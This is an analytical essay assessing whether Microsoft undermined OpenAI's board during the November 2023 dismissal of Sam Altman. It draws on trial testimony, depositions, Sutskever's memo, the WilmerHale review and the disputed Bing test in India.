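Plan B closely matches the stronger charge. But the evidence for it is a newspaper's summary of a magazine's account of a private call, and a plan does not prove that anyone carried it out. The outcome resembled Plan B, since Altman returned and most of the old board left, but this is also weak evidence because OpenAI's staff and its other investors wanted the same result.

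Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff as defensive. According to GeekWire, he said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join Microsoft's competitors. He may well have meant this, but such an offer can protect Microsoft and put pressure on the board at the same time. Microsoft might also have foreseen that its offer would weaken the board without wanting it to. The present evidence better supports the charge that Microsoft disregarded the board's role as a safety check than the charge that it set out to defeat it.

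Musk's lawyers made a stronger charge in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the version of his suit that went to trial. They called the episode a "coup" and alleged that Microsoft and Altman forced all but one of the directors to resign and replaced them with "compliant allies". Several of their claims about the crisis rest on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a client believes but cannot yet prove. The messages released in 2026 support the claim that Microsoft commented on candidates, but not the claim that it demanded the directors' resignations. OpenAI's staff did demand them.

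In court, Musk's side put the point more modestly. His lawyer argued that Nadella "played a role in getting Mr. Altman his job back", according to a New York Times report quoted in Vogel's *Trial update* (2026). The legal claim, however, was that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity's purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let that claim go to trial, citing evidence from 2022 and earlier about Microsoft's knowledge, and none from the board crisis. Microsoft's lead lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that the arguments about Altman's dismissal were a distraction, according to Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jury did not rule on whether Microsoft had wronged the board.

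Other critics have alleged less than Musk's lawyers did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that "profit-motivated actors", including Microsoft, had pushed to reverse the dismissal. But it mainly criticized OpenAI, whose nonprofit it suspected of giving in to the profit motive. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023), observed that the board had all the governance rights but the investors had the money, and asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, concluded that "the money won" and expected OpenAI to move further from its "safety-first roots". Levine and Meyer described who had power and who benefited, but neither said Microsoft had broken a duty.

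More recent academic criticism also doesn't depend on how Microsoft behaved in November 2023. In the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026), the law professor Alexandra Andhov describes research that found a gradual "mission drift" at OpenAI, as a small group of key funders and the need for capital put pressure on its safeguards. That criticism covers a decade of decisions.

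Toner, the most important witness among the former directors, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it also made the employees' threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. This supports the claim that Microsoft weakened the board's position, though the board faced other pressures too. In the published accounts of her testimony, she did not say that Microsoft had acted wrongly or had meant to defeat the board's decision.

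### Choosing one's own overseers

Even if the hiring offer was blameless, Microsoft's part in the talks about a new board raises a problem. The new directors would have the old board's power to limit Microsoft's licence by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Musk's lawyers argued in their complaint that a "captured" board would have "every reason to delay" such a declaration.

There is some doubt about the AGI limit. Luciano-Adams reports that Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, described the 2023 agreement as giving Microsoft access to AGI as well. But TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* still described the limit as current in September 2025, so Microsoft probably gained that access later. Either way, the directors' other powers gave Microsoft enough reason to care who sat on the board.

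Nadella had a duty to Microsoft's shareholders and none to OpenAI's charity. After he testified, Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that a man with a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit had personally vetted the directors of a nonprofit. Toberoff went too far when he added that Microsoft was "essentially choosing" them, because it had suggested none of the three people who formed the initial new board. But a conflict of interest arises when someone takes part in a decision that should serve one purpose and has a strong reason to serve another, even if they don't get their way.

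Microsoft's conflict of interest affected what Nadella said. He worried about Greene's and Gordon's ties to Google and Amazon, and OpenAI might have shared that worry, since both companies were backing rival AI work. But commercial rivalry is a poor test for directors whose Charter could one day require them to stop competing and help another lab. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. According to GeekWire, Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed the maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He may have been right about what OpenAI needed that week, but the charity's directors were responsible for making that judgement, and Microsoft had a financial interest in the outcome.

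Microsoft replies that Altman asked for its views and that the board could have ignored them. According to The American Bazaar, when a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could have done if the board had ignored its recommendations, he answered "None".

Altman's request does not settle the matter, because he held no office at OpenAI that week and could not make it on the charity's behalf. He also had a conflict of interest, since the new board would oversee the investigation into his dismissal. This defense of Microsoft would be much stronger if the directors had asked it for names, since a board may consult whomever it likes. Nadella could have told Altman that Microsoft should not comment, or sent his views straight to the directors, who would then have known their source and could have discounted them.

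The directors were formally free to ignore the advice, but by that Tuesday nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for jobs at Microsoft. Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the proposed board, which suggests he wanted their consent as well as their opinion. GeekWire described the exchange as close to a "shadow veto". That may overstate Microsoft's influence, because Summers joined despite Smith's objection. Microsoft took part in a choice it should have stayed out of, though it may not have changed the result. This is a less serious wrong than overriding the board, but it is easier to establish because the evidence is in the executives' own messages and does not depend on why Microsoft made the hiring offer.

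## The case that Microsoft acted within its rights

Nadella has defended Microsoft's conduct in press interviews on 20 November 2023, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, and in court testimony on 11 May 2026, and his account has stayed much the same. He said the board dismissed Altman without warning and would not clearly explain why, and OpenAI's staff were about to quit. If they did, he wanted them to join Microsoft rather than Google, Musk's company xAI or a new firm of Altman's. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and denied demanding that it reinstate Altman.

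The denial leaves room for Nadella to have helped bring about Altman's return without demanding it. The American Bazaar reports that he also testified that he needed to be the adult in the room, and to get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return to its leadership. This is thin evidence because it is the outlet's paraphrase, but it fits Smith's written promise to support Altman. Nadella had sounded more neutral in 2023, when WRAL TechWire quoted him as "open to both options" for Altman and as leaving the choice to OpenAI's board, management and employees. Microsoft plainly cared who ran OpenAI, so its defence has to rest on what it was entitled to do about that.

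### Freedom to leave and freedom to hire

OpenAI's board did not own the company's employees. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar people from working for a competitor, so that workers are free to change jobs. Nadella said on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that he would leave the decision to individual employees, but that if they were going to leave OpenAI, he wanted to make sure that "Microsoft was a choice for them".

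OpenAI's researchers were free to leave, but that freedom would have been worth little if the employers best placed to hire them had to turn them away. Microsoft was one of the few companies with enough computing power for them to continue their work. Requiring Microsoft to refuse them would have limited their choices in order to protect a board decision that most of them had no part in.

Microsoft may never have promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff, which would be unsurprising because American competition authorities are suspicious of such promises. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Apple and Google, over agreements not to approach one another's employees. A narrow promise that is part of a genuine partnership can be lawful, but a careful lawyer might still leave it out.

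Microsoft's right to hire OpenAI's staff does not settle whether it should have used that right. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people can have a right to do something wrong, meaning that others may not stop them but may still blame them for doing it. Critics can therefore accept the employment-law argument and still object to Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, using its freedom to hire against the board whose authority it had accepted.

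Microsoft could also offer OpenAI's staff something close to their old jobs, with the same machines and a licence to the same models. Swisher pointed out in the interview that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was trying to hire them too, but he could offer only new jobs. Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft could do by itself what the two companies had been doing together. "We have the compute, we have the data," he said. This made Microsoft's offer more valuable to the staff, and therefore a greater threat to the board.

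A defender can rightly reply that Microsoft did not wrong OpenAI's employees by making them a better offer, since they were free to refuse it. But the employees are not the ones with a complaint. To show that Microsoft also acted in good faith toward the directors, a defender must explain what interests Microsoft had to protect.

### Customers, the investment and rivals

Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that he wanted to protect and fight for its investment in OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported. He also said he had tried to assure customers that their services would continue.

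The appeal to customers is the weakest part of this argument, because Nadella undercut it at the time. He told Swisher that even if everything at OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could keep innovating "without a blip". If so, no customer needed OpenAI's staff to move to Microsoft. His claim is hard to reconcile with his later testimony about a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, but Microsoft needed OpenAI's researchers more for future models than for existing ones, and chief executives tend to exaggerate when calming customers in a crisis. On this reading, the offer mainly served Microsoft's future position in AI and did little for existing services.

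Microsoft's investment only partly supports this defence. Its stake was a claim on OpenAI's future profits, and it would have been worth very little if OpenAI's staff had all gone to Microsoft. Microsoft would then have paid about $25 billion more to replace what it had already bought. The job offer could protect the stake only if OpenAI held together and few people accepted. It was still a rational way to salvage something if OpenAI collapsed, but Microsoft had a strong financial reason to hope that the directors would give way before anyone had to move.

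Nadella's fear of rivals was partly commercial too. He told Swisher he did not want the team "to get splintered and the mission to get jeopardized", and someone who cared only about safe AI might have shared that worry. At trial, however, he talked about Google and xAI. A safety researcher who moved to Google could have continued that work there, and Microsoft would have borne most of the loss.

The defense of Microsoft doesn't depend on noble motives, though. OpenAI took money from a company that answers to shareholders, and OpenAI's directors could have predicted that it would protect itself. It is fairer to ask whether Microsoft faced a real danger and whether its response went further than the danger required. The danger was real, since resignations had begun on the first night and nobody could be sure how many would follow.

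### A second-best plan

Nadella said in his deposition that he had made the offer "in a world of bad choices", according to GeekWire, and that he preferred OpenAI intact. The estimated cost supports him, since a company would not lightly spend that much on people whose work it already has the right to use. When Swisher suggested that he might be getting OpenAI for free, he replied that Microsoft had been "happy on Friday morning". Microsoft's shareholders were more optimistic about the plan, and the podcast's introduction credits the news of Altman's hiring with adding $56 billion to the company's value.

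Nadella's reluctance to absorb OpenAI is limited evidence for the defence. He might have offered to do it as a threat or a fallback, and people who make threats usually hope not to carry them out. "Intact" is also ambiguous. OpenAI could have stayed intact under Murati or Shear, and Microsoft said it would work with either, but Nadella wanted Altman's team kept together and had told OpenAI that Microsoft would back Altman whatever he did.

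Microsoft would probably have publicly announced its offer to Altman and Brockman even if it had been certain that the board would not change its mind, which suggests that the announcement was a fallback rather than a threat. Nadella made it on Sunday night, after the talks had failed and the directors had chosen Shear. Altman and Brockman had no jobs at OpenAI, and any rival could have hired them on Monday.

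Smith's Saturday evening message is harder to explain that way. It gave Altman somewhere to take his colleagues while he was still negotiating with the board. Microsoft could have prepared the papers and kept quiet about them. Its best answer is that others also wanted Altman, and he might have committed to one of them over the weekend. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the directors should have found out last.

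### The directors kept their votes

Microsoft could not appoint or remove directors. On Sunday, a day after Microsoft had promised Altman its support, the directors refused to reinstate him and hired someone else. They also won concessions from Altman in the final settlement. When Swisher asked on Monday whether the partnership would continue if the old board remained, Nadella said that this was not his decision and that he was happy to keep working with OpenAI.

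Sutskever's testimony helps Microsoft. He said he voted to reinstate Altman, whom he had just voted to remove, because he feared that the instability caused by the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said. In Piedmont Exedra's account, he blamed the firing itself for the danger, although the article also mentions, as background to his vote, that hundreds of employees were saying they would leave for Microsoft.

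Altman's testimony, if accurate, would help Microsoft's case more. According to the Daily Journal, he testified that he had accepted the board's decision when the directors "asked me to come back the next morning". That was Saturday, before Smith's message and well before the public offer, so the directors may have begun to waver before Microsoft had offered anything. Altman has an interest in saying so, and the directors may only have asked him to come back and talk. But his call with the board early that morning does show that the two sides were back in contact.

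The argument doesn't answer the charge that Microsoft overrode the board, because directors can keep all their legal powers and still find a decision too damaging to uphold. A better version concedes this but holds that the power to dismiss a chief executive has never included protection from the consequences. Employees may resign, customers may leave and investors may refuse to put in more money. If the directors find those consequences unbearable, they may simply have misjudged them. But this version depends on which consequences Microsoft was entitled to add, and we can't determine that from the directors' votes.

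Nadella's statements about Microsoft's own power are also hard to reconcile. In court he said Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its views on new directors. On 20 November he told CNBC that "something has to change around the governance" and that he expected a good dialogue with the board about it, as NBC New York (2023) reported. Any partner may try that kind of persuasion. But the same day he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would "definitely ensure" that some of the needed changes happened, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), which it could not do without power over the board. He may have been talking to nervous customers again, but the directors could read the interview too.

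### Must a board explain itself?

Nadella's most persuasive complaint is about the board's silence. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft first wanted to know whether Altman's dismissal involved fraud, financial misconduct, a security risk or an ethical violation, but it never got a clear answer. Nadella said on 20 November that he had "not been told about anything" apart from "some breakdown in communications", and he came to suspect jealousy.

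The complaint rests on a reasonable principle: people who ask others to make a large sacrifice should give them some grounds for thinking it justified. The directors asked OpenAI's employees and its largest investor to accept a shock that might ruin the company, and offered only one vague charge about candour. They could not expect people to assume they were right.

But deferring to a decision can mean either believing it is correct or just leaving it in place. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and the losing side must pay even if it thinks the verdict is absurd. Similarly, Microsoft could have thought the board foolish and still not been free to undo its decision. As Jones noted at the time, the directors did not technically need to notify investors at all.

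The comparison with juries favours the critics less than it first appears to. Juries earn compliance because both sides present evidence in open court, a judge supervises, and the loser can often appeal. OpenAI's directors offered no comparable procedure. They were legally entitled to say little, but nobody was obliged to trust them, and an employee who resigned because the board would not explain itself did nothing wrong.

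The directors' silence did not mean that they had no reasons. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Boards often say little about a dismissal because they fear being sued or want to protect the people who complained, so an outsider who hears nothing should be unsure. Yet Nadella told Bloomberg that he remained confident in Altman and his leadership, and gave this as the reason for hiring him. If Microsoft did not know whether the board had found fraud, that was a quick judgment. The board's silence was a good reason for Microsoft not to support the directors, but a much weaker reason to back Altman.

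It also matters how hard Nadella tried to get an explanation, and his accounts differ. At trial he said he had talked with board members and got no clear answers. Yet he told Swisher on 20 November that throughout the weekend he "quite frankly didn't engage with the OpenAI board", and that D'Angelo was the only director he knew. Later in the same interview he mentioned "my conversations with them" and said they had raised no concerns about Altman. Perhaps he spoke briefly to one or two directors and did not count that as engaging with the board. If he had little contact with them before Sunday night, he can still complain that they did not call him, but he can less easily say that they refused to explain.

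### What Microsoft could have done instead

If Microsoft was entitled to act against the board's decision only to protect something serious, and only when no milder response would have worked, then its defence depends on what milder responses were available.

Microsoft's gentlest option was public neutrality. It could have kept OpenAI's services running, worked with whichever chief executive the directors chose, and hired nobody until the crisis was over. Its statement of 17 November came close to this. Neutrality would have given the directors the most freedom to act, and nobody could have accused Microsoft of overriding them. It would also have left Altman, Brockman and the researchers who had already resigned free to join Google or start a rival company. That is a lot to ask of a partner that had diverted computing from its own AI teams to build up OpenAI. Staying neutral would not have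 been wrong, but good faith did not require it.

A time-limited offer, made after Microsoft had heard the board's reasons, would have been a better compromise, provided the deadline applied to the directors and not to employees. A deadline for employees would have increased the pressure on the board, because people who must decide by Wednesday cannot wait to hear the directors' side. Microsoft could have told the directors on Saturday that it wanted an explanation by Monday evening, in confidence if necessary, and that it would then make its offer with or without one. Until then, it could have hired only people who had already left OpenAI. This would have prevented the directors from blocking Microsoft by staying silent, while keeping Altman and the first researchers to leave from joining competitors.

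This plan also has drawbacks. "Explain yourselves or we will start hiring" is an ultimatum, even when a partner says it politely. Rivals would not have waited until Monday, and some employees who had not yet resigned might have gone to them. The directors also might not have said more in private to a company that plainly admired Altman. Still, they would have had a chance to make their case before Microsoft committed itself.

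Microsoft's announcement was fairly close to this. Nadella's statement came about two and a half days after the dismissal and named only two people, both already out of their jobs at OpenAI. He also told Swisher that he had met Shear on Sunday night and explained Microsoft's commitments to OpenAI and to Altman, and that Shear was "good with all of that". If Microsoft had offered nothing beyond what it announced, the defence would largely succeed.

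Microsoft went further in private, when it told Altman about the subsidiary and apparently did not tell the directors. Nadella complained to Swisher that a partner deserves "to be consulted on big decisions". By that standard, Microsoft should have called the directors before it messaged Altman, because preparing a place for OpenAI's dismissed chief executive was a big decision.

The assurance of jobs for every employee is the hardest part to defend. It covered hundreds of people who had not resigned, and the staff letter refers to it as already given, so Microsoft gave it before most of them had formally threatened to leave. Nadella could answer that a smaller offer would have split the team and that recruiters were ready to hire anyone Microsoft left out. That is a good reason to prepare a larger offer, but a weaker one for letting the whole staff know about it before the directors had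 been given a deadline to explain themselves.

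## Whether the dismissal was safety oversight, and what Microsoft knew

Microsoft could have overridden a safety check only if the directors were acting as a safety check when they dismissed Altman. OpenAI's board also had ordinary duties, such as choosing executives and dealing with their quarrels. If the directors removed Altman only because he managed people badly, Microsoft may still have shown too little respect for their authority, but the case against it would be much weaker.

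### Sutskever's memo and its main source

The fullest known record of the case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had already described his concerns to them when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting screenshots. On the first page, he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

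Much of the case was about management. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reviewed Sutskever's memos and a separate set of notes by Dario Amodei for a 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. They found no single decisive item in either. The allegations ranged from offering two people the same job to misleading colleagues about safety requirements. But Sutskever connected the pattern to safety, concluding that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

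One part of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review new models before release. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior executive, thought about that review for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in the same month as the dismissal. Murati testified about what seems to be the same episode at the 2026 trial. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the joint safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, and she said "no".

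The memo and the testimony are not independent, because Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He never asked Kwon about the episode, and he admitted in his deposition that he had not known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Murati's account is better evidence, because she was describing what Altman said to her. She was running a rival AI company by the time of the trial, but she had given Sutskever the screenshots in 2023, when she worked for Altman, and she wanted to rehire Altman within days of his dismissal. She therefore seems unlikely to have invented the story to get rid of him.

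### What the directors said

Toner testified that the directors had "no one single cause" for the dismissal. They described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the jury that he did not accept the witnesses' descriptions of him as dishonest.

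The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to GeekWire, Toner and McCauley said in depositions that they had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that OpenAI could make a major release without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought the launch showed that OpenAI had poor procedures for decisions that affected its mission.

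Altman replied, reasonably, that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. Few people at OpenAI expected the release to matter as much as it did. The episode is better evidence that the board was poorly informed than that Altman deceived it.

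*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Toner also made a more serious allegation in May 2024, when she said publicly that Altman had given the directors misleading information. She said some of it concerned the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. Farrow gave this some support in *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio interview, when he mentioned allegations that Altman had deceived directors and executives about the safety tests a product needed. If Toner is right, Altman misled the board about safety, which it existed to oversee.

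Toner had a personal reason to distrust Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. A defender of Altman can say that Toner was protecting her seat, but a chief executive trying to remove an outside director who has criticised the company would also fit the description "resistance of board oversight". Sutskever agreed with Altman about the article and still voted to dismiss him, so the quarrel over Toner's seat cannot explain the whole decision.

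### Evidence that safety was not the cause

The directors' public statement gave Altman's lack of candour as the only reason for his dismissal. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, then told staff in a memo that the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communications. *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023), a blog page that collected early reports, quotes Axios's account of the memo. Emmett Shear, the newly appointed chief executive, wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

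Lightcap was not a director, and press reports that weekend listed him among the executives who wanted a new board. Shear is a better witness because the directors had just hired him and had good reason to tell him the truth. But he ruled out only a specific dispute about safety, which is consistent with Toner's testimony about a pattern with no single cause.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. The departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving, and Taylor and Summers oversaw it for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion and dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security.

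That last finding is the strongest evidence against treating the dismissal as safety oversight, but it is weakened by OpenAI's failure to publish the reasoning behind it. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI, but they produced no written report. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about the investigation, Farrow said that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with the hundreds of pages published from the firm's work on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

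It is also unclear who heard the findings. Altman told the New Yorker he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this an "outright lie", in a passage that thezvi quotes. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

On thezvi's reading of the New Yorker article, the lawyers who conducted the review concentrated on possible crimes and on finding a way to clear Altman. His description of the investigation as "mostly fake" goes further than the evidence supports, but a review that looked mainly for crimes could easily have missed lawful conduct that made the board's work impossible. A finding that the directors did not have to dismiss Altman also doesn't settle whether they had good reason to.

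### When a lie is a safety matter

A middle view is that the directors dismissed Altman over his candour and were still protecting safety. A part-time board learns about a lab's models mainly from its chief executive, and it can order more tests or delay a release only if it knows that this is needed. If the chief executive falsely tells the directors that a model has passed a review, they will not give such an order, so he can release the model without disobeying them. They may not discover the falsehood until after the release, if at all. A board that waited for a proven safety failure before dismissing him would be relying on information from him that it had reason to distrust.

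Under international auditing standards, an auditor who doubts the integrity of a company's managers so seriously that their written assurances are unreliable must decline to give an opinion on the accounts, even without having found a false figure. Similarly, directors could lose the ability to oversee a lab's safety without knowing of any dangerous model.

The middle view works only if the falsehoods concern things the board needs to know to do its job, or are so frequent that the board cannot trust the chief executive about those things. Otherwise, every lie would count as a safety matter. Dismissing Altman for claiming to be a champion table tennis player, for example, would not have been safety oversight. Farrow recounted in the WNYC Studios interview that Altman had apparently told colleagues this and turned out to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman said it was probably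 a joke.

Some of the allegations meet that condition. Toner's claim about safety processes meets it most clearly, although it rests largely on her word. Altman's alleged statement to Murati about the joint safety board also counts, because the directors relied on senior executives to make sure that reviews took place, and an executive who wrongly believes the lawyers have waived a review will not insist on it. The stories about job offers and internal rivalry matter less, but they could reasonably have made the directors less willing to trust Altman on other subjects.

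The directors most plausibly dismissed Altman partly out of concern for safety and partly because of ordinary complaints about management. They handled it badly. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and he came to regret relying on second-hand information. Poor preparation reflects badly on the directors' judgement but does not change their purpose. Sutskever also confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, a remark the staff complained of in their letter. He thought she was wrong, but she was plainly judging the decision by that mission.

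### What Microsoft's executives believed

Kevin Scott set out Microsoft's "best understanding" of what caused the conflict in his email on Sunday morning, 19 November. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on an Indian trade news site, reprints the email in full. Scott gave two causes, both concerning Sutskever.

The first reason was competition for computing power. OpenAI's researchers wanted more GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but the company was giving many of them to the division that built products such as ChatGPT. Scott saw this as a natural tension that had existed everywhere he had worked. He thought the researchers failed to appreciate that they had so many chips only because the products had succeeded. The second reason was personal. Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever and was making progress on a problem that Sutskever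 had been unable to solve.

Scott thought the other directors had been "highly susceptible" to Sutskever's complaints. Two of them, he wrote, were "effective altruism folks" who would have liked unlimited money to build AGI "just to study and ponder". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Scott added that none of the other directors had enough experience of running things to see that firing Altman would make their concerns worse.

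The email doesn't mention candour, the only reason the board had given in public. It doesn't mention safety either, unless the remark about effective altruists counts. Scott knew OpenAI well, and his account of the rivalry may be right, but it only explains why Sutskever might resent Altman. Sutskever's accusations could still be true, since people with a grudge are sometimes the first to collect accurate evidence.

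The quarrel over GPUs may have had more to do with safety than Scott thought, because the division of chips within OpenAI could affect how much safety research it did. In 2023 Sutskever was helping to lead OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. According to thezvi, four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. OpenAI disputes the claim that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. Nobody has shown that the team's shortage of computing power influenced the directors.

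Nadella's explanation at trial was close to Scott's. He guessed at "some jealousies or communications", as The American Bazaar reported, and did not think safety was the problem. Given what Lightcap and Shear had said, he had reasonable grounds to think that a dispute about a particular model had not caused the dismissal, but much weaker grounds to think that it had nothing to do with the board's ability to oversee safety.

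### Whom Microsoft could have asked

It is unclear how hard Nadella pressed the directors for their reasons. But he testified that their explanation "didn't sort of suffice", according to People Matters, and nothing suggests that any director gave him a fuller one.

The directors had some reason for secrecy before the dismissal, since they feared Altman would stop them if he found out. Their silence afterwards is harder to justify. The published testimony does not fully explain it, but the memo suggests one reason. Most of the memo's evidence came from Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive. Describing that evidence in any detail could have exposed her as its source while she had to lead a staff largely loyal to Altman. The directors may also have worried that anything they told Microsoft would reach him. That worry would have been reasonable, since Microsoft promised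 Altman its support on Saturday evening.

The directors could still have briefly told Nadella, in confidence, that several senior people had accused Altman of misleading them, partly about safety reviews, and that they could not name those people yet. By saying almost nothing, the directors left Microsoft to rely on other people's theories, so they bear much of the blame for what Microsoft did not know.

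Murati was not a director, but she knew much of the evidence, and Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. She had called Nadella and Scott on Friday, but Scott did not mention in his email asking her why the board had acted, or any answer she gave. She might have refused to tell them, but she might also have been the one person who could explain to Microsoft the concern about the joint safety board, which Microsoft's own staff helped to run.

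Altman also knew part of the answer. People on a tense call after the dismissal told the New Yorker that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not remember saying this. Microsoft's executives were in touch with him throughout the weekend, but they could hardly have relied on his account alone, since he was the one accused.

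### The test in India

Microsoft also had some direct experience of OpenAI's safety procedures. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 account of its safety practices that it and OpenAI set up the joint safety board's processes in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. The companies had agreed on capability levels at which a model needed review before its first release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times article that Microsoft had bypassed this procedure. He said Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint safety board's approval first. He said the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

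Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That phrase is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the joint board's processes dated from 2021, unless the body had changed its name or form. Microsoft had also given a different explanation, which Semafor published in February 2023, saying that its chat tests in India used earlier models.

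Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised the New Yorker's findings. The magazine also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without approval. Microsoft's confirmation supports Kokotajlo's claim about which model it used. The confirmation does not by itself show that Microsoft lacked approval, but the company's earlier denials make its statements about the test less reliable.

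McCauley learned of the test when an employee stopped her after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings, according to the New Yorker. This would be a good example of the problem the directors described if Altman knew about the test at the time, but Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI's leaders were not told when it happened.

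The episode gave Microsoft a conflict of interest. If the directors objected to how Altman handled breaches of the safety procedure, one of those breaches may have been Microsoft's. There is no evidence that Nadella considered this in November 2023, or even that he knew the details of the test. But others at Microsoft knew what the company had tested and whether it had approval, so the company had more reason than most outsiders to suspect that a complaint about Altman's candour might involve safety.

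### Not knowing and not waiting to learn

Ignorance usually excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. *Culpable Ignorance*, a 1983 paper by the philosopher Holly Smith, examines cases in which someone fails to learn something and later does harm because of it, such as a doctor who neglects to read a medical journal and then gives the wrong treatment. The doctor sincerely believes he is helping the patient. If he deserves blame, it is at least for the earlier failure to read the journal. The law has its own tests of what a defendant must have known, but whether ignorance was blameworthy is a useful question for judging Microsoft's conduct morally.

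As far as anyone knows, Microsoft had not seen the memo or heard Murati's allegation, which is a good defence against the charge that it knowingly defeated an attempt to protect safety. Even if Nadella had asked more questions, he might have learned little, because the directors were guarded and Shear would probably have told him what he told the public.

Microsoft's haste is harder to excuse. About 32 hours after the dismissal, Smith sent a message promising to support Altman. Scott did not send his account of the causes until the following morning, so Microsoft chose whom to support before its executives had written down even a theory of why the board had acted. The resignations gave them a reason to hurry, but did not justify backing Altman regardless of what the directors had found.

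Nadella knew of the accusation, which the board had made publicly. He lacked the evidence for it, but that gave him little excuse for helping Altman regain his post as if the accusation had been answered.

By Tuesday, Microsoft's executives knew the question was still open, because Altman had told them about the planned investigation. When Brad Smith objected to Summers, he treated the possibility that directors would rule against Altman as a risk. A company waiting to learn the truth would have wanted directors willing to do so.

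## Whether Microsoft's offer decided the outcome

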